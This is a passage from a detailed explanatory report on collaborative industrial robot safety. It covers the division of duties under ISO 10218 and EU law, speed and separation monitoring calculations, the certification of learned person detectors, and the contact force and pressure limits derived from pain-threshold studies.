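- which cybersecurity functions it has, and which updates and other measures the employer must provide

This is much more than the general description that the 2011 edition required, but it is written for an engineer. A production manager who reads that the effective mass is 10 kg and the response time is 0.1 s has the correct information but may not know what it implies.

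Part 2 is also limited because it assumes that the public cannot enter the workplace and that everyone near the robot is a working adult. If the employer takes a school class past the bench, the integrator's assessment does not cover the children.

### What employers owe

Most legal duties of the user, usually the employer, come from outside ISO 10218. In the EU, a 1989 framework directive makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work, including risk assessment and training. A 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to choose suitable machines, maintain them throughout their working life and have them inspected after installation. Employers must also arrange a special inspection after events that could make the equipment unsafe, including modification work. Member states put both directives into national law.

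At the bench, the employer must train the worker and anyone else who regularly comes near, such as the colleague who walks past. Supervision includes noticing when people start reaching around the scanner and finding out why. As in the tunnel, they may have a good reason that the original rules did not account for.

Upkeep affects the integrator's calculations. If the brakes wear until the arm takes 0.4 s to stop instead of 0.3 s, it travels 0.20 m while braking instead of 0.15 m. A safety distance that the integrator set with less than 5 cm to spare is then too short, even though every sensor still works. The employer must have the stopping time checked, because the worker cannot see a difference of a tenth of a second.

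In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 adopts both parts of ISO 10218 and provides for a third part, addressed to users, which has no ISO counterpart. A3 is the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group that also helped revise the ISO standard. The addition seems sensible because the employer controls the installation for far longer than the manufacturer or integrator does.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has no regulation specifically for industrial robots. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their energy before servicing. It can also use the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. R15.06 is not law, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry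 recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. An employer who ignores R15.06 does not automatically break the law but will find it hard to claim they did not know about the hazard.

The general duty clause applies only to serious harm, while ISO's contact limits are based on the point at which pressure starts to hurt. A robot arm that regularly bruises a worker's hand could therefore exceed the ISO limits without breaching the clause.

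### What workers owe

Standards place very few duties on workers. ISO 10218 defines an operator as a person who performs tasks, and its requirements are mostly about protecting that person.

Under the 1989 European directive, workers must take care of their own safety and that of others as far as possible, in accordance with their training and the employer's instructions. They must use machines correctly, leave safety devices connected and report serious dangers. These obligations do not reduce the employer's responsibility. In the United States, employees are also legally required to comply with safety rules, but OSHA can penalise only employers.

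These duties mostly satisfy the consistency rule, partly because they refer to training. It is hard to accuse a worker of breaching a duty by hanging a coat over the scanner if nobody has explained that this disables it.

### European machinery law and the AI Act

EU product law applies to whoever puts a machine on the market or into service. The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in early December 2026, but the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risks.

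Under both laws, the manufacturer of a complete machine must assess its risks, meet essential safety requirements and declare that it conforms. An integrator who combines a robot, a gripper and a scanner normally counts as a manufacturer, as does an employer who builds a machine for the company's own use. The robot maker supplies assembly instructions and a more limited declaration, because an arm without a task is not yet a complete machine. The Regulation also requires designers to distinguish between people who only share a space with a machine and people who interact with it, and to consider the psychological stress the interaction may cause.

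The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also covers machines that use AI for safety. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. A camera system that slows the arm when it recognises a hand is a safety component under the Act. A camera that only locates housings in the tray also counts as one if its failure would endanger somebody.

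This duty has not yet taken effect for machinery, and it will no longer come directly from the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the products to which those rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that provide a consistent level of protection to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

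Until then, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI systems comply. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The transfer could also leave machinery without an explicit rule that the people overseeing high-risk AI must have authority. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over, which mainly concern how manufacturers design and monitor their products. General workplace law still requires training, but an explicit rule on authority would have matched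 the principle that nobody should be responsible for what they are not allowed to change.

### When the employer changes the gripper

Suppose a supplier starts oiling the housings, and they slip out of the gripper at the bench. A technician replaces the gripper's broad rubber pads with narrow steel jaws from a catalogue. The job takes 20 minutes, and production resumes.

Replacing the rubber pads with steel jaws doesn't change the software, so the speed limit, checksum and performance levels stay the same. Suppose the integrator limited the contact force to 100 N. The rubber pads would have pressed on 2 cm² of a hand, giving a pressure of 50 N/cm². The steel jaws press on only 0.2 cm², which raises the pressure to 500 N/cm². The safety function still works as designed, but it now allows enough pressure to cut the hand. If the jaws are also heavier, the arm may take longer to brake.

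The employer must make sure that somebody reassesses the application. If the integrator's handbook lists these jaws as an approved alternative, the employer only has to follow its conditions. Otherwise, whoever chose and fitted them has done part of an integrator's job. ISO notes that users can also hold any of the other roles, so the employer becomes the integrator for this change, whether or not it realizes this. The employer can hire the original integrator to do the assessment, but that firm has no obligation to return unless asked.

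The information needed for the assessment is scattered:

| Party | What it should know | What it probably does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Stopping times, reliability of the safety functions | That this bench exists |
| Original integrator | Contact points, measured forces, settings | That somebody changed the gripper |
| Gripper supplier | Shape, weight and gripping force of the jaws | How fast the arm moves them, and near whom |
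| Employer | Who works at the bench and how often | How to calculate or measure contact pressure |
| Worker | Where hands really go during the task | What limits the integrator assumed |

An employer who bought the installation under the 2025 edition can give a consultant the handbook, which should contain much of the integrator's knowledge. An older installation may come with much less information. ISO also exempts robots made before the new Part 1 appeared in February 2025, so the buyer of a second-hand arm may lack the manufacturer's data too. Somebody has to measure the pressure that the new jaws exert on a hand, because nobody could have measured it before the technician fitted them.

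From 20 January 2027, under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, including an employer, takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the part it affects. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes new protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

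The employer has probably made a substantial modification if the bench now needs a second scanner wired into the robot's safety controls. In that case, the employer must assess and document the modified machine and declare that it conforms. If rounded caps on the jaws bring the pressure back to its old value, the modification is probably not substantial.

The rule is reasonable for major rebuilds, but it gives a company that wants to avoid the paperwork a reason to conclude that the jaws need no further protection, because the employer's status depends on what protection the change requires. Acting on that incentive would be unwise, since workplace law requires an assessment whatever the employer's status under product law.

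### Clearer boundaries and small employers

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the new role definitions draw clearer boundaries of responsibility. This is convincing for the boundary between manufacturer and integrator. Part 1 covers the hazards of the bare robot and Part 2 those of the application, and the manufacturer must give the integrator the figures it needs. An arm that takes longer to stop than its data sheet states is the manufacturer's mistake, while ignoring the data sheet is the integrator's.

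The boundary between integrator and employer is much less stable, since a technician with a screwdriver can move from one role to the other in 20 minutes. The study compares the wording of standards, so it cannot show whether people in factories recognise when they take on another role.

The main objection is that small employers inherit risks they cannot judge, and Hartmann and colleagues give it some support. The new edition leaves the method of risk assessment to ISO 12100 and the structure of handbooks to another standard, so readers must consult several documents. Hartmann and colleagues expect engineering costs to rise even for simple applications, partly because measuring contact requires special equipment. They also expect limited disruption, because leading manufacturers and advanced integrators followed the drafts and already do much of what the standard requires, but that preparation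 does not help a workshop with one robot and no safety engineer.

Small employers probably had less influence on the text as well. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) puts the expert group behind the revision at 160 members, most of them from industry, including robot manufacturers. ISO allowed trade unions and employers of all sizes to take part in drafting, but a small company can rarely spare someone for years of meetings.

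However, small employers had the same risks before 2025, with less information about them. A consultant who visits the bench today can start from documented forces, areas and settings. Under the 2011 edition, the consultant might have had only a statement that the application was suitable for collaboration. The objection is better directed at the assumption that information is enough than at the new edition. The employer has the authority to change the gripper but lacks the ability to judge the consequences, and a longer handbook alone does not provide that ability.

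An integrator could close much of this gap with little extra work. Part 2 already requires the handbook to include a section on tools. That section could list, in plain language, the approved grippers, the greatest weight and sharpest edge the assessment allows, and the changes that require calling the integrator first. The employer could post the list inside the control cabinet, where a technician would see it before fitting the steel jaws.

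## Keeping a safe distance: how the machine monitors the person

The usual way to make a robot stop before it touches anyone is **speed and separation monitoring**, in which the machine measures its distance from people and slows or stops in time. The integrator has to calculate how much distance that requires. At the bench, this method protects the colleague who walks past much better than the worker who takes the housings, because the worker's hands have to come closer than the method allows.

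### The monitoring loop

The control system repeats the following steps many times a second.

1. Sensors measure where people are.
2. The controller calculates the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop before contact.
3. As the measured gap approaches that distance, the arm slows down, which also reduces the gap it needs.
4. If the gap still becomes too small, the arm stops, and a safety function checks that it stays still.
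5. Once the person has moved away, the arm speeds up again, or restarts if the rules for restarting allow it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built an early version, which Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*. Laser scanners measured the position and velocity of anything moving near the robot. The system used the robot's reported position and velocity to calculate a minimum distance, compared the actual gap with it, and sent the robot a command to stop or restart.

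### Calculating the gap

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066 and is now in ISO 10218-2. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* both give it with the same six terms:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance. In the simplest case, the person walks straight towards the arm at a constant speed while the arm moves towards the person and brakes at a constant rate. The person then covers a distance equal to their speed multiplied by the time the arm takes to react and stop. The arm covers its full speed times the reaction time, plus half that speed times the braking time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* simplifies the formula in the same way.

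The table applies it to the arm at the bench, which reacts in 0.1 s and brakes from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s. The person walks at 1.6 m/s. The last column assumes that halving the arm's speed also halves its braking time.

| Term | What it covers | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's travel until the arm has stopped | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| Sr | The arm's travel while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
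| Ss | The arm's travel while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C | Intrusion: how far a body part can get past the sensor before it responds | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the arm's position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| **Sp** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.05 m** | **0.65 m** |

The three allowances, 0.16 m in total, are illustrative. For sensors that monitor a flat field, Bricher and Müller give the intrusion distance in millimetres as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. If that size is 30 mm, the intrusion distance is 128 mm.

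The person's walking makes up more than half of the gap, so the gap depends heavily on how long the arm takes to react and stop. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because both the person and the arm keep moving. Worn brakes that take 0.4 s instead of 0.3 s to stop the arm add 0.21 m, mostly because the person keeps walking in the meantime.

Slowing the arm to half speed shrinks the circle that must stay clear around the gripper from about 3.5 m² to 1.3 m². *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out that this is an advantage where people are only passing by.

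The slowdown can also be gradual. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. As a person approaches, the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the edge of the outer field to zero at the edge of the inner one. With these edges at 1.05 m and 0.40 m, the arm at the bench would run at half speed when someone was about 0.73 m away. The formula requires only 0.65 m at that speed, so the gradual slowdown leaves a small margin.

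The arm has to stand still while the worker takes a housing, unless the integrator permits contact and limits its force. For gaps under 0.5 m, the calculation uses 2.0 m/s, the speed of a reaching hand. The hand covers 0.20 m in the 0.1 s before the arm begins to brake, and the allowances bring the required distance to 0.36 m. The worker's hands are about 0.3 m from the gripper during the handover, so even an arm moving very slowly would be too close.

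### What the calculation assumes

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a convention. Bricher and Müller explain that integrators use it, or 2.0 m/s at close range, when nothing measures the person's actual speed. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* uses 2.0 m/s throughout and states that the robot can always stop in time if the person never exceeds that speed.

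ISO 13855 (2024), the standard on positioning safeguards, describes its approach speeds as proven in practice, but it excludes running, jumping and falling and covers only people aged 14 and over. A colleague running towards the arm at 3 m/s would reach it about 0.28 s after crossing the 1.05 m boundary, while the arm was still moving at roughly 0.4 m/s, even if the sensor had located them perfectly. Allowing for this runner would require a gap of 1.61 m.

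The calculation also assumes a dependable stopping time, which is reasonable for an arm bolted to a bench but much less so for a robot that walks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. The robot may also walk towards the sensor, which adds its speed to the person's. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and does not claim the resulting distance is certified.

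The simple calculation also treats everyone as walking straight at the arm. Most people who pass the bench walk alongside it, so the arm often slows for someone who would not have reached it. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach, which can reduce these unnecessary slowdowns where the layout determines where people walk.

### How sensors detect people and what they miss

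Integrators mostly choose the sensors themselves. In Tech Briefs' *Sound off how do collaborative robots spot human operators*, NIST engineer Joe Falco calls detection an implementation detail that the safety standards leave open. His examples are laser scanners at ankle height, camera systems and light curtains.

A **laser scanner** sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. A scanner at ankle height reliably detects a worker's legs but not a hand reaching out above them. When the worker leans over the bench, the hands may be most of an arm's length closer to the gripper than the feet are, so an intrusion allowance of 0.13 m would be far too small. A trolley can also hide the worker's legs. In early work on this problem at NIST, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) added monitoring for blocked views to their laser tracking system, as described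 in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*.

A **light curtain** is a row of parallel beams between two posts. It detects that something has crossed the line, but not where the person goes afterwards. People can also reach around it. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf, a consultant at the sensor manufacturer Leuze, explains that the previous edition of ISO 13855 did not properly account for reaching underneath. The lowest beam could be 300 mm above the floor, which leaves plenty of room for an arm.

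The new edition lowers that limit to 200 mm and allows at most 400 mm between beams, to stop people climbing through. The top beam must still be at 900 mm, so two beams are no longer enough. People can still reach over the top, and the allowance for this can be up to 1.2 m, more than the whole gap calculated for the bench.

A **3D camera** measures depth across an entire scene, so it can detect a hand above the bench as well as a foot on the floor. Its accuracy falls with distance, and it cannot detect anything hidden behind another object. Bricher and Müller compared positions from a depth camera with those from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body. Within 4 m of the camera, depth errors were around 10 to 15 cm. Beyond 5 m, some exceeded half a metre.

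Cameras also produce false readings. Bricher and Müller discarded implausibly small depth values, because mismatches between the camera's two images can make an object appear to be almost at the lens. This prevents unnecessary slowdowns, but an integrator who copied the filter would have to make sure that nobody could get that close to the camera.

### Why learned detectors are hard to certify

A conventional sensor reacts to anything large enough, whether a person or a cardboard box. A learned detector is a neural network trained on example images to recognise people or individual body parts. It can let the arm keep working when a trolley rolls past, and apply a stricter limit to a head than to a hand.

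Bricher and Müller tested four such detectors with a collaborative robot arm. After a person appeared, the robot took so long to reach a safe speed that the allowance for the person's movement alone could approach 1.4 m, compared with 0.64 m at the bench. Some detectors also had trouble with partly hidden people and outstretched arms, and missed people entirely in certain poses. They describe their system as a feasibility study that still needs fail-safe behaviour and certification.

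Proving that a detector is reliable enough is harder than making it accurate. ISO 13855 defines a conventional sensor's detection capability by whether it detects a specified test piece, so a laboratory can move a rod of a given thickness through the field and check the result. But no test piece can represent every person, including one crouching under a bench in a dark coat with a crate in front of their face.

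*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) notes that collaborative applications commonly need performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years with one camera.

For ordinary electronics, engineers avoid such tests by calculating reliability from the known failure rates of components. But a neural network can fail without any component breaking. Its errors also tend to persist. If it does not recognise someone bending over a crate, it will probably keep missing them until they stand up. A second camera with the same network may well miss them too, so duplicating the equipment helps less against these errors than against a broken wire.

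*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* proposes a system for predicting a region that should contain the person's future position with a chosen probability. This seems more useful than predicting a single position with no measure of uncertainty, but the probability holds only if conditions in the factory resemble the data used to set it. The system is also designed to flag images unlike its training data, though it can miss some of them.

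Standards for such systems are still developing. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, divides AI into systems that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, systems that need additional measures, and systems that they cannot yet assure. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and the IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them. IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors that protect people, including combinations of sensors.

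If a certified scanner enforces the minimum gap, an integrator can still use a learned detector to slow the arm further, but never to speed it up. This restriction removes most of the productivity gain that makes learned detectors attractive, which is probably why researchers keep trying to certify them.

### The cost of caution

A robot arm programmed always to allow for the worst case slows down unnecessarily much of the time. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, a robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. The best learned detector shortened the robot's cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner, and by up to 35% compared with a robot that always moved slowly. However, the experiment involved only one person and one task, with ten repetitions per method.

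Another way to avoid needless stops is to predict what the person will do. The classical rule assumes that someone approaching at 1.6 m/s will continue at that speed. If the person is already slowing by 4 m/s², they will cover 0.32 m instead of 0.64 m in the 0.4 s that the arm needs to stop, so a gap of 0.73 m would be enough. But if they change their mind and walk on, that gap will be too short by up to 0.32 m.

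*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, June 2026) tested a controller of this kind on a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots. A **control barrier function** is a number that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. Here it is the smallest gap expected during an emergency stop, minus a buffer of 0.25 m. The controller limits how fast this margin can shrink, and the limit falls towards zero as the margin runs out. It repeats the calculation 500 times a second, so it can correct many wrong predictions early, and the buffer is meant to cover the rest.

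Parma and colleagues built two versions. Method I follows the planned path as closely as it can but may swerve any distance to avoid the person. Method II can also slow down, but must stay within a narrow tube around the path. Their baseline never leaves the path and slows or stops according to the classical rule. With the study's settings, that rule allows a speed of 1.0 m/s only when the person is at least 1.48 m away and requires a stop at 0.49 m.

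| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed in 15,000 s of simulation | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Planned points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean path error in simulation | None, by design | 3.84 cm | 1.43 cm |
| Mean path error on the real arm | None, by design | 2.32 cm | 1.13 cm |

The study's headline result is that Method II's mean path error was 63% lower than Method I's in simulation. On the real arm, it was about 51% lower. Both figures compare the two new methods with each other, and they measure how closely the arm followed its path, not how safe it was.

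The comparison with the baseline shows more clearly how much caution slows the work. Method II completed 19 times as many laps, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the study also reports that the baseline averaged 15% of its planned speed, which should have been enough for roughly 145 laps instead of 41. All three controllers responded to the same recorded human movements, so the simulation also leaves out how a real person might react to an arm that swerves.

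Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on the real arm shows the limits of that guarantee. When the person moved quickly towards the arm, the margin sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving closer. The controller was braking the arm or directing it away, but the arm could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues acknowledge that this is potentially hazardous and suggest a larger buffer, which would reintroduce some of the delay.

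The software is also some way from meeting certification requirements. It missed its deadline for finding a solution in 0.0004% of its cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. After each failure, it only repeats the previous command for 2 ms, which is probably harmless by itself. But an engineer seeking performance level d would have to show that such failures almost never combine into a dangerous one.

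### Who answers for the assumptions

In speed and separation monitoring, the machine watches the person, a task it does much better than the worker did with the stop button. But it can only monitor what somebody has specified. If the colleague runs into the moving arm, the scanner and brakes may both have worked as intended, and the error was assuming that nobody would run.

Under the consistency rule, the integrator should be responsible for that assumption. The integrator has the authority to set the fields and the ability to measure stopping times, while the colleague cannot tell whether the boundary is at 1.05 m or 1.61 m. Using the standard's walking speed does not remove this responsibility, because ISO 13855 requires users to confirm that their application fits its assumptions. Similarly, Erdorf says the new dynamic distances bring greater accuracy but also "more responsibility for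 the users of the standard".

The integrator needs the employer's help, because the employer knows that people hurry past the bench when the shift ends. Records of movement can help too. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a system that tracks where people stand and walk, then proposes new zones. Such data are useful for finding a field that covers the wrong part of the floor, but they are weak evidence that nobody will ever run, since a few ordinary weeks may not include an emergency.

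If running is likely, the integrator could extend the boundary to 1.61 m, but the arm would then slow down for many more people who are only walking past. A waist-high rail across the direct route may be better. It forces people to go round, and the detour needs to add only 0.56 m to a runner's path for the arm to stop in time. The rail has to be open at the bottom so that the scanner can still detect people's legs.

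## Limiting the force of contact

At the bench, the worker's hands come closer to the gripper than distance monitoring allows, so the handover needs another method. **Power and force limiting** permits contact between a person and a moving robot but keeps the force and pressure low enough to avoid injury. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the association of German statutory accident insurers, lists active measures, such as force sensors and monitored speed, and passive ones, such as padding and elastic grippers. Under this guidance, integrators should still keep contact to a minimum.

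An arm with force sensors can stop or back away when it meets resistance, which limits how long it pushes but does little to reduce the initial impact. In the spring model described below, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 ms after contact, while the arm at the bench takes 100 ms to react. The integrator therefore has to limit the arm's speed at contact.

### Free impact and clamping

In a **transient contact**, the arm bumps into a body part that can recoil, such as a hand in mid-air. In **clamping**, known in the standards as quasi-static contact, the arm traps the body part against something, such as the bench top. For most of the body, the limits for transient contact are twice those for clamping, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. The higher limits don't apply to the skull, forehead or face.

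ISO/TS 15066 defined the two types of contact inconsistently. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022, *ISO/TS 15066*) point out that it first distinguished them by whether the body part can recoil, then added how long the force lasts. Suppose the arm pins a hand to the bench and backs off after 0.2 s. The hand could not recoil, but the contact was brief, so an integrator could argue for either type. The UR10e has roughly the same effective mass as the arm at the bench. Kirschner and colleagues list its permitted speed as 1.25 m/s if the integrator treats the trapped hand as free, and 0.28 m/s if not.

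According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 distinguishes the types of contact by whether the person can move away. This test is safer because a trapped hand takes the full force of the impact, however quickly the robot arm retreats.

### Where the limits come from

DGUV's table covers 29 points on the body, grouped into 12 regions. Each point has a pressure limit and each region has a force limit. For clamping, the force limit is 140 N for the hand and the chest, and 65 N for the face. The pressure limit for the back of the hand is 190 N/cm² on the non-dominant side and 200 N/cm² on the dominant side.

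ISO/TS 15066 adopted these values, and the 2025 standard keeps them unchanged in an informative annex (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). Since 7 September 2026, EU authorities have presumed that a machine built to the European edition meets the legal safety requirements that edition covers.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held the body part still while a machine pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 mm wide, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 N per second until the subject pressed a button to signal that pressure had turned into pain.

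Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the pad of the non-dominant index finger, the median threshold was 185 N/cm², and the middle 80% of subjects ranged from 84 to 341 N/cm². DGUV set the limits at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, which is 270 N/cm² for that point. About three quarters of the subjects therefore felt pain at a pressure below the limit.

DGUV's institute for occupational safety, by contrast, derived the force limits from 180 publications. They are estimates of the force at which very slight injuries begin, below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injuries. The doubling for transient contact also comes from the literature. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary for this reason.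 The table presents measured pain thresholds and estimates of injury in the same way.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The integrator has to convert the force limit into a speed limit for the arm. ISO/TS 15066 provides a simple model for this, which treats the arm and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps.

1. The arm, with effective mass m_R and speed v, hits a body part of effective mass m_H that is at rest.
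2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment.
3. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H) is their **reduced mass**.
4. The spring has stored that energy, which equals F²/2k for a spring of stiffness k under a force F.

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

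The table applies this to the arm at the bench, which has an effective mass of 10 kg, using the specification's values for the body and its limits for transient contact.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Forearm | 2 kg | 40 N/mm | 320 N | 1.24 m/s |
| Back | 40 kg | 35 N/mm | 420 N | 0.79 m/s |
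| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |

At 1.0 m/s, the robot arm stays within the force limits for the hand and forearm but exceeds those for the back and chest. The chest is softer than the hand and has the same force limit, but it doesn't move aside as easily. A free hand is so light that the arm knocks it away, and only 0.28 J of the arm's 5 J goes into compressing tissue, compared with 4 J in the chest.

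ISO/TS 15066 approximates the arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, but the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. For a light arm made by Franka Emika, Kirschner and colleagues list 5.5 kg by this rule and 2.9 kg by a calculation that accounts for posture. The rule usually overestimates the mass, which is the safer error, but Zanella and colleagues warn that it can underestimate the mass in some postures and so permit too high a speed.

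### Trapped hands and sharp edges

A hand trapped against the bench top cannot recoil, so the model treats its mass as infinite and the reduced mass becomes the arm's full 10 kg. The force limit also drops to 140 N. Together, these changes cut the permitted speed from 1.36 to 0.16 m/s. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) also gives 0.16 m/s for a KUKA arm with the same effective mass and 20 kg of moving parts.

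An integrator who halves the force limit but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg would calculate a speed limit of 0.68 m/s, which is more than four times too high. Zanella and colleagues find the same omission in ISO/TS 15066, which lowers the force limit for clamping without changing the masses. They conclude that its approach may underestimate the risk, especially to the neck, hands and arms.

As with the steel jaws, the pressure can be too high even when the force is within its limit. At 1.0 m/s, the model gives a force of 206 N on a free hand, well under the 280 N limit. If a sharp edge of the housing touches only 0.2 cm² of skin, the average pressure is about 1,030 N/cm². The limit for a brief blow to the back of the non-dominant hand is 380 N/cm². To meet it, the arm would have to slow to 0.37 m/s, or even further if the pressure peaks along the edge.

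Zanella and colleagues say that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. This is true only until the area is large enough that the force limit becomes stricter than the pressure limit. Padding does not remove the need for a force limit because, as DGUV explains, a soft, broad impact can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over without much pressure on the skin.

Slowing the arm everywhere is the simplest solution, but it makes the work much slower. For the Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of about 2.2 m/s for a blow to a free hand. If the controller has to allow for the arm clamping somebody's face, the limit is 0.10 m/s. DGUV therefore wants the layout to rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and accepts clamping only of the hands and arms, where it cannot be prevented entirely.

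At the bench, the integrator could keep the arm below shoulder height, run it at no more than 0.63 m/s, and program it to turn the housing's sharp edge away from the worker. If a hand could get trapped only in the last 10 cm above the bench top, the arm would need to slow to 0.16 m/s just for that stretch, which would add about half a second per housing.

### How integrators measure contact

The integrator has to check the result on the finished installation. In the method DGUV describes, the arm hits a measuring device. The device contains a spring chosen to match the stiffness of the body part and a sensor that records force at least 1,000 times a second. Pressure can be measured in the same collision or a separate one. Before the test, the integrator switches off any limit that is not a safety function, or allows for the worst case, because such a limit might fail in a real collision with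 a person.

The force reading depends heavily on how the measuring device is mounted. DGUV has the device fixed in place so that results are repeatable, even for collisions in free space. A device that can move still weighs much more than a hand. The one in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) weighs 5.3 kg. According to the spring model, the same blow at 1.0 m/s would produce very different forces across these cases.

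| What the arm hits | Mass in the model | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| A free hand | 0.6 kg | 206 N |
| A measuring device that can move | 5.3 kg | 510 N |
| A fixed device, or a trapped hand | Infinite | 866 N |

A fixed measuring device registers about four times the force that a free hand would feel. A robot arm that passes a test on it is therefore also safe in free impacts, though one that fails may still be harmless to a hand that can recoil. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a newer device, which DGUV's institute developed from tests with volunteers, that behaves more like a human body.

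Calculating the contact force cannot replace measuring it. Kirschner and colleagues ran four commercial arms into a fixed device at speeds calculated to keep the force on a trapped hand within 280 N. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. One arm, the Techman TM5, produced 427 N at one point and 292 N at another 20 cm further out, at the same speed. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the speeds calculated for a hand that is free to move, because they expected forces above 500 N, the most their device could take.

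The model also fits DGUV's experience poorly. Under the model, a spring three times as stiff should raise the force by about 73%, yet DGUV reports that exchanging the springs changed the readings only slightly. The model leaves out how the arm's joints flex and its controller reacts in a collision, which may explain the difference.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a permissible speed for one contact point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, which they consider uneconomical for a workplace that changes often. They suggest publishing maps of each robot's measured forces so that an integrator can start near the right speed. This would shorten the work, though the integrator would still need to do the final check. Factories that change grippers every week would benefit most.

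### Pain as the threshold

People who want faster robots consider pain too strict a threshold. Demaitre reported this objection in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (2016), the year ISO published the limits. Behrens and colleagues also expect pain-based limits to make robots slow, and cite studies in which bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the force that starts to hurt. Kirschner and colleagues instead object that pain does not measure the severity of an injury, which a risk assessment has to rate.

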